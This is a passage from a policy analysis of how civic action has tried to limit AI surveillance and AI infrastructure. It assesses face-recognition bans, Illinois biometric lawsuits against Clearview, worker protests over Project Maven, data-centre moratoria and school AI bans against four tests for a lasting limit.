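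Secure enclaves are much faster. They process readable data in a sealed part of a chip that even the server's owner isn't supposed to inspect. In 2024 Apple announced a cloud system that uses specially secured servers for similar purposes, and in 2025 WhatsApp announced one based on enclaves. But users have to trust the hardware. In October 2025 researchers extracted secrets from Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment that cost under $1,000, although they needed physical access to the server.

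Differential privacy addresses a different risk, that a trained model may reveal something about the people in its data. It adds random noise during training so that no one person's record changes the result very much. Barez and colleagues note that the noise reduces accuracy, and they list keeping the drop below 3% for models with billions of weights as an open research problem.

For an assistant that reads private messages, running a small model on the phone avoids most of these drawbacks, but the user gets a less capable assistant and shorter battery life, and still has to keep the phone secure.

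## What civic action would have to accomplish

People can't encrypt their faces in public the way they can encrypt messages. Smart (2021), in *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning*, reviews technical defences, such as glasses and make-up designed to confuse face recognition, and finds that they typically lack strong guarantees. They can also backfire. In a scenario from *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), protesters hide their faces, and the government responds by improving its software and eventually identifying people by their irises or the way they walk. A law against using face recognition at protests would protect even people who don't use these defences, as long as the police obeyed it.

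Civic action can therefore limit the use of a capability that nobody can remove. People have tried passing local and national laws, suing companies, refusing to do the work, opposing data centres, persuading public institutions to stop using a tool, and electing politicians who promise limits.

### City bans on face recognition

On May 14, 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). About 18 cities had banned police use by the end of 2020, and five more followed in 2021 (Biometric Update, *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*). The movement stalled after that. Anchorage, Alaska, passed a near-total ban in April 2023, but other places were already reversing theirs.

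Virginia replaced its ban on local police use of facial recognition in July 2022, after one year. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributes such reversals to rising crime and lobbying by developers. In March 2024, voters in San Francisco, where the movement for these bans began, passed Proposition E, which loosened the limits on police surveillance.

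New Orleans shows how police use of face recognition can continue despite rules meant to control it. The city council banned the technology in December 2020, a month after The Lens revealed that the police had been using it while denying it for years. The council lifted the ban in July 2022 and required regular reports instead. From early 2023 to April 2025, officers also received live alerts from Project NOLA, a private non-profit run by a former policeman. About 200 of its cameras compare passers-by with a list of roughly 250 people. At least 34 arrests followed the alerts, and the police reported none of them to the council, according to Biometric Update.

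The police chief paused the alerts because they might break city law. But Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) reports that Project NOLA still runs searches for state and federal agencies and sends the city's police unsolicited tips. Its founder says the network is accountable because the people who host the cameras, such as bar owners, can unplug them, but people walking past have no such choice.

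The Markup (2021) reported that police elsewhere have said a ban on using face recognition software still lets them accept matches from another agency. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) disagreed in the case of Northampton, Massachusetts, where the law forbids spending even staff time on face recognition. Whether a ban covers matches from other agencies can therefore depend on a few words in the law.

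Campaigners still win sometimes. On February 5, 2026, more than 60 people came to a public hearing in Milwaukee, where they learned that the police were still using face recognition while drafting a policy on it. The police chief banned it the next day, but only until the department finishes its policy (Holmes, 2026, *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it*). In October, a San Diego council committee backed ending police use of licence-plate readers, a move the mayor can veto (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*). In November, the council voted against the city's surveillance cameras (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*). But in March, the council in Fresno, also in California, passed a resolution supporting face recognition at City Hall.

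### Suing under the Illinois privacy law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. Anyone whose data a company takes without consent can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or on purpose. In 2019 the state's highest court ruled that people can sue without proving any further harm.

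Facebook agreed to pay $650 million over its photo-tagging feature, and in November 2021 it announced that it would shut the feature down and delete the face data of more than a billion people.

Clearview AI was a harder target. The company had copied billions of photos from the internet without asking anyone, and it sold police a tool for searching them by face. The ACLU sued in 2020. Under a 2022 settlement, Clearview may not sell access to its database to most private companies in the United States, and it had to stop selling to Illinois police for five years. It could still sell to federal agencies and to police in other states. In 2025, a judge approved a settlement in a separate class action. Clearview couldn't afford to pay the people in the photos in cash, so the settlement gives them a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million, and their compensation depends on how well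 the company does.

European regulators have had less success. The Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, but the company has no office in the European Union and called the fine unenforceable.

The Illinois law has also become weaker. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that every scan counts as a separate violation. White Castle, a restaurant chain that had about 9,500 employees scan their fingerprints at work, estimated that it could owe over $17 billion. The legislature responded in 2024 by allowing each person to recover only once. At $5,000 each, the same employees could get at most $47.5 million. That is still enough to make a company ask for consent, but a very large company might pay instead.

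### When workers refuse

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's involvement in April 2018, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it wouldn't renew the contract. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

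Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took on much of the work and won a $480 million contract for it in 2024. Google dropped its promise about weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and in December the Pentagon launched an AI platform for its staff with Google's Gemini as the first model. Google had also become less tolerant of protest, and in April 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government.

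For several years, the employees changed what their own company built, and engineers who refuse can make a project slower and more expensive. But they couldn't stop a customer from using other suppliers. Similarly, several large companies stopped selling face recognition to police in June 2020, partly under pressure from their own staff, as Smart recounts, but Clearview kept selling it. The AI company employees who backed the July 2026 petition on pacing asked for help from governments, whose rules could also cover rival companies.

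### How much data-centre opposition has delayed

Opponents of data centres mostly worry about electricity bills and water, but the buildings they block would have held chips for training and running AI. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same period.

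States then joined in. On July 14 New York imposed a one-year pause on new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) calls it the first statewide moratorium. Maine's legislature had approved one earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. Texas stopped issuing some environmental permits for data centres in September, and Oregon did something similar in October.

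Local bans have so far had much less effect than one might expect from their number. In October, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined projects with about 21 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity in areas with local moratoria. It found that the bans would probably delay only three projects, totalling 2.3 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The other bans did not cover the project's site, did not affect a permit the developer still needed, or were not in force at the relevant time. This count excludes the Texas freeze.

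SemiAnalysis expected the United States to add 38 GW in 2027 and 62.2 GW in 2028. If all 2.3 GW dropped out of the 2027 total, additions would fall by 6%. At that rate of growth, this sets the buildout back by

ln(38 ÷ 35.7) ÷ ln(62.2 ÷ 38) ≈ 0.13 years,

or about seven weeks. Shortages of power and grid equipment also hold projects up, so even some of the delays that campaigners celebrate might have happened without them.

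Texas could matter a lot more. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) forecasts that the state will provide close to 30% of the capacity added in 2028. If none of that capacity were built on time, the same calculation gives a delay of eight or nine months. That is an upper limit, since some projects already have their permits and others could move elsewhere.

The November elections made a long freeze more likely. Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas, had promised a moratorium until the state passes new laws, and the legislature doesn't meet until January. In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, Thomas (2026) counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. Those states have 158.6 GW of planned capacity. In *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*,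 Wilden (2026) reports that the energy analytics firm Orennia estimates the capacity newly at risk at 191 GW.

Most of the 158.6 GW of threatened capacity wasn't about to open anyway. If it is 41% of the national pipeline, the whole pipeline is about 387 GW, more than six times what SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028. Thomas also points out that the governors promised pauses and new rules, not permanent bans. A company that pays for its own power and grid connections could satisfy many of the opponents and then build as much as it had planned.

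### Schools and police forces that give up a tool

A public institution can decide not to use a tool without waiting for a new law. The two largest American school districts did this with generative AI in September 2026. New York City banned student use in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026).

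New York had tried this before, blocking ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023, but it reversed the decision four months later. Many children had also started using AI at home before the new policy. In a Common Sense Media survey that OPB reported in October 2026, nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion. A school can still keep AI out of lessons and exams, but it has little control over homework.

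The evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. A Stanford review in November found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. A temporary ban makes sense if the districts use the time to find out which uses help.

Police forces have also abandoned some AI tools. Rutgers' *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026) describes how Los Angeles dropped two crime-prediction programs after critical audits and Chicago ended a list of people it considered likely to be involved in violence. Evaluators had found little evidence that the list reduced crime. It's easier to give up a tool that doesn't work, so as AI improves, campaigners will have to rely less on pointing out its mistakes.

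### Four tests for a limit

Most of these efforts fell short in at least one of four ways, which suggest four tests for any new limit:

1. **Power:** Does it bind the most powerful users, such as national governments and the largest companies?
2. **Duration:** Does it last after the public loses interest?
3. **Displacement:** Does it still work if the activity moves to another supplier, agency or place?
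4. **Timing:** Does it arrive before people depend on the tool?

| Case | Power | Duration | Displacement | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City face-recognition bans | No, federal agencies are exempt | Mixed, several places weakened theirs | No, police can get matches from others | Partly, some police already used it |
| Illinois law and Clearview | Partly, it binds companies but not federal agencies | Yes, since 2008, with smaller penalties | Partly, Clearview can sell to police elsewhere | Yes |
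| Google and Maven | No, the Pentagon carried on | No, the promise lasted under seven years | No, Palantir took over | Yes |
| Data-centre moratoria | Yes, the largest companies need permits too | Unknown, most are temporary | Partly, builders can go to other states | Too late for most of 2027, in time for 2028 |
| 2026 school bans | No, they bind pupils and schools | Unknown, New York's last one was brief | No, pupils can use AI at home | No |

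The Illinois law does best overall, probably because it doesn't depend on officials staying interested. Anyone affected can sue, and their lawyers get a share of the money. It also passed before face recognition was widely used, so few businesses had a reason to fight it.

Campaigners could combine the strengths of these cases in one law on police face recognition. It could cover matches from private networks and other agencies, which would close the gap in New Orleans, and let people sue, as in Illinois. It would have to be national to bind federal agencies. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to this than any US law. Since February 2025 it has banned building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, and it restricts police use of live face recognition in public places. But it has exceptions for serious crimes and doesn't apply to national security, so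 it too restricts the most powerful users least.

### How surveillance could weaken its opponents

All these routes need people willing to sign letters, speak at hearings and join protests. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, July 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney argue that AI surveillance could make such people rare. They imagine systems that detect every broken rule, from shoplifting to jaywalking, identify the person responsible and issue a fine immediately. People who know this will avoid anything that might look wrong, even if it is legal. Penney calls this a chilling effect. He and Schneier say it gets stronger when the surveillance is personal, when people are unsure what might get them into trouble, and when the watcher has authority over them.

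Schneier and Penney's main concern is how surveillance affects social change. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were once both illegal and widely considered immoral. Many people came to accept them before the law changed. This could happen only because some people broke the law and others saw that the results weren't terrible. If surveillance had caught everyone at the start, there would have been no such examples. They conclude that social progress becomes impossible to the extent that surveillance prevents such experiments.

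There is some evidence for the chilling effect. Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about 20% after Edward Snowden's revelations about American spying, although reading them was legal. An effect of this size could be enough to stop a movement. Suppose each supporter of a campaign recruits 1.2 new people, who then do the same. A group of 100 leads to about 620 recruits in the tenth round. If fear makes people 20% less likely to join, each supporter recruits only 0.96 people, and the tenth round brings in about 66. (The recruitment rates are invented, and reading an article is much less risky than joining a protest.)

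AI also reduces the number of people whose cooperation a government needs. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 and a large network of informants, any of whom could have refused an order or leaked it. Using software for surveillance removes many of these opportunities.

The Milwaukee hearing is mixed evidence for this argument. One speaker said he lived in fear every day. Police had put another on what they called a "target list" of protesters and their associates, which included a reporter. Both still spoke, and the police chief changed course within a day. Surveillance hadn't made civic action impossible there, but nobody knows how many people it kept away.

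Schneier and Penney recommend bans on face recognition, stronger privacy law, limits on the most invasive uses of AI, and breaking up close alliances between governments and technology companies. A reader asked how this could happen when the people in power want the surveillance. The essay doesn't answer this. If the essay's argument is right, timing matters a lot, because a campaign for limits is easier to run before the cameras can identify everyone who joins it.

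### What limits can cost

Limits also harm people, although the victims are harder to identify. Milwaukee's police said face recognition had helped them find suspects in shootings and sexual assaults, and their union warned that the ban could shift danger onto residents. Such claims are hard to check. When the ACLU asked for records of 16 cases the department had cited as examples, several of the police reports didn't mention face recognition. This makes the benefit uncertain but doesn't rule it out.

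Companies can also shape limits to suit themselves. Microsoft supported Washington State's 2020 law on government use of face recognition, and the bill's sponsor worked for the company. The law required testing and public reports but let police continue using the technology. Data-centre rules can favour big companies without anyone intending it. Amazon or Google can afford grid upgrades more easily than a small competitor, and a pause on new construction makes existing data centres more valuable.

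The third objection is that the activity will move abroad. Fortune (2026) says that China's government can build data centres with little local resistance, while developers in the United States increasingly can't. Morgan Stanley's analysts don't expect a national moratorium, because it would weaken the United States against China. The objection is strongest for data centres, since a company that can't build in Texas may build overseas, where American inspectors would find it harder to check how the chips are used. It is much weaker for police cameras, because Milwaukee's police can't move their investigations abroad, and China gains nothing if the department stops using face recognition.

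Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause works only if officials use it to gather data, make projects more transparent, and bring legislators, companies and residents together. Otherwise the same dispute will resume when the pause ends, and the projects' benefits will have been delayed for no reason.

### Public opinion and political money

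Voters are much more united against data centres than against police face recognition. A Gallup poll found that 70% of Americans oppose data-centre construction in their area, according to Ground News. When Pew asked in late 2021 about widespread police use of face recognition, 46% thought it would be good for society, 27% thought it would be bad and 27% weren't sure. This split may help explain why politicians found it easy to weaken the face-recognition bans when crime rose. The stronger opposition to data centres suggests that limits on them could last longer, at least while electricity bills stay high.

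Most early political money favoured lighter regulation. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation. These sums favour lighter regulation by more than nine to one, but they exclude smaller donors and money that arrived later in the campaign. Most of the money was meant for legislative races. In the races for governor, which had more effect on data centres, candidates who wanted a pause won even in Texas.
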